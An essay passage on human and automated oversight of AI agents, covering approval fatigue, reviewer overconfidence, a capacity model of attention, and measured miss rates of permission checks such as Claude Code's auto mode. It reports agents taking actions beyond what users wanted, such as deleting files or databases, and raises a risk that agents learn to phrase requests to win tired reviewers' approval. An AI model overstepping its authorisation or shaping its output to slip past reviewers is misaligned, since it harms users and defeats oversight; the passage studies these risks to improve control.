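Many prompts leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the files, and a short command can run a script whose contents the user never sees. The storage manager's prompt might have named the old database without mentioning that finance had opened it ten weeks earlier.

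Showing people more information about an agent's work doesn't reliably help them judge it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, with 12 participants in each. In the first, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. The researchers later built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

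*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 programmers, also found that confidence was a poor guide to whether code was correct. A coding agent sometimes produced code with a defect that the visible tests didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

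An obvious failure made them more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people. If it holds more widely, the storage manager might read requests closely the day after a disaster and stop once the next few deletions had gone well.

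Developers who review code carefully may not review an agent's actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without close review. These self-reports don't show that inspecting diffs caused the difference.

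### Attention as a limited supply

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose attention runs down as requests arrive. The chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. A manager with a capacity of 25 would catch every dangerous request up to the 25th, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

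Sending more of an agent's actions to a human reviewer means fewer run unreviewed, but it also tires the reviewer. Turan simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, chosen to be hard to judge. With the reviewer's capacity set at 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. Turan adds that an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer.

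Suppose the storage agent makes 100 requests, and one of them, at a random position, is harmful. By Turan's formula, a manager who reviews all 100 catches it about 56% of the time. A filter that sent the manager only 25 requests would do better as long as it included the harmful one more than 56% of the time, which is not a demanding standard.

Turan assumed the shape of the decline rather than measuring it in people, so the result shows what fatigue of this kind would do. The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiredness during the session explains just a small part of what they missed. Reducing the number of prompts would not be enough if people weren't reading the first ones.

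Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a slower decline in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate a task stop practising it and gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for its rare failures. After a year of leaving the databases to an agent, the storage manager might not remember which departments use them.

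Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents will learn to write that way, which makes the next approval even easier. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened. Some of their evidence that people lose skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. But even a manager who sensibly stops checking an agent that is nearly always right will lose practice.

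### What an automatic check can judge

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to software. In August it made auto mode, the check in the study, the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an early version works. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. Most other actions go to a language model, which quickly decides whether to allow each one and leans toward blocking when unsure. Before blocking an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. If the action is still blocked, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

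The second look cut needless interruptions from 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff, with the first stage alone, to 0.4% with the full process. But misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With the 17% and 0.4% rates, the check would be worth about 7.9 in the storage calculation, more than the manager's 3.5. However, 52 actions are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely.

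The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The storage agent therefore couldn't win approval by writing that nobody used the old database, but the check also wouldn't receive the server's access records. It would have to judge the command to delete a particular database against the request to "cut our storage bill". It would probably block the command, because Anthropic instructs it not to treat a vague request as authorising a destructive step. Yet in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger and then wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

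In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested the permission checks in three coding agents on tasks whose instructions left out some of the limits. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. Claude Code's check approved 54% of the actions that broke such limits, Qwen Code's approved 80%, and the one in OpenAI's Codex approved 93%. Claude Code's check also blocked 37% of the permitted actions. A check with Claude Code's error rates would be worth about 2.4 to the storage company, which is less than letting the agent act alone.

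These results are consistent with the 89%, which was for commands that anyone could recognise as dangerous. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned, so the checks had no reliable basis for judging them. A person who knew the unwritten rules might have done better.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests. Claude Code's check approved 8% of the forbidden actions and blocked 2% of the permitted ones, which would raise its value to about 8.3. When the agents repeated the full tasks and could see the rules, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Using stronger models didn't consistently improve the original decisions. The researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answers, so the rules were complete and correct, whereas a company would have to work out its own.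 Still, one sentence about finance's records would probably have helped the storage company more than a check by a stronger model.

### Asking people fewer and better questions

If people read plans more closely than prompts, a company could ask them to approve a plan and then let the agent carry it out. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this as one way to reduce fatigue, since one decision replaces many. But someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out. A plan that listed each database with the date someone last opened it would leave less room for such mistakes.

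Another option is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. The storage agent could compress files and move duplicates freely, but would need approval to delete a file that has no copy. That might leave the manager a few requests a month, few enough to investigate properly, whereas 500 requests would take more than eight hours at one minute each. Someone still has to correctly identify which actions are reversible, and some reversible actions also do harm, such as moving finance's database to slow storage in the week a tax return is due.

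For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be reversed. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may have clicked out of fatigue. For example, the manager may have approved 30 deletions with little thought, so those approvals may not show that the manager is comfortable with deletions in general.

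Who decides also matters. Mitchell and colleagues would not let anyone who benefits from an approval give it. The storage manager is tempted to approve because he or she wants a lower bill, while the head of finance doesn't have that incentive and knows about the quarterly visits. But the head of finance might refuse too readily if another department pays for the storage, and a small company may have nobody who is both independent and well informed.

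Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention, much as Anthropic's vendor did. A manager who approved several planted requests in a row would need a break, a lighter load or a different job. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

People could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do, but Yan found that they often don't. One group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the excessive actions therefore reached them as prompts, and they approved so many that about 60% of the excessive actions went through, more than with either of the other methods. An "ask" rule postpones the difficult judgment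 until a time when the person may be busier.

### Whether an automatic check is still human control

People are arguably still in control when a model approves or refuses actions under rules that people set. A company that caps payments at $1,000 has decided against larger payments, even though software refuses each one. Users of auto mode can add prohibitions, switch it off or take back individual decisions. The tracking condition for meaningful human control requires a system to respond to people's reasons, and a check that stops 89% of clearly dangerous commands may do that better than a person who stops 14%. Turan would accept delegating some kinds of decision if the operator agrees to the delegation, limits it to those kinds and can revoke it.

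One reason for the opposite answer is that users don't set all the rules. They can edit what auto mode treats as trusted, blocked or exempt, but Anthropic writes the rest, including how the model should recognise consent. Someone who never opens the settings has chosen none of the rules. Nobody decides on the particular deletion either, and it may be that nobody understands the check well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Mitchell and colleagues' argument about lost skills also applies, since people who stop reviewing actions may become unable to tell whether the rules still suit the work.

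Each answer seems right for some companies. If the head of finance wrote the rule that protects financial records, regularly reads a list of what the check allowed and blocked, and can change the rule, people control what the agent may do even though nobody approves each action. If the company just left the default on, Anthropic has much of that control.

Rules written in advance will also miss some cases, and a person then has to decide those. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its study suggests this will work only if the reviewer has few requests to read and knows what the company stands to lose.
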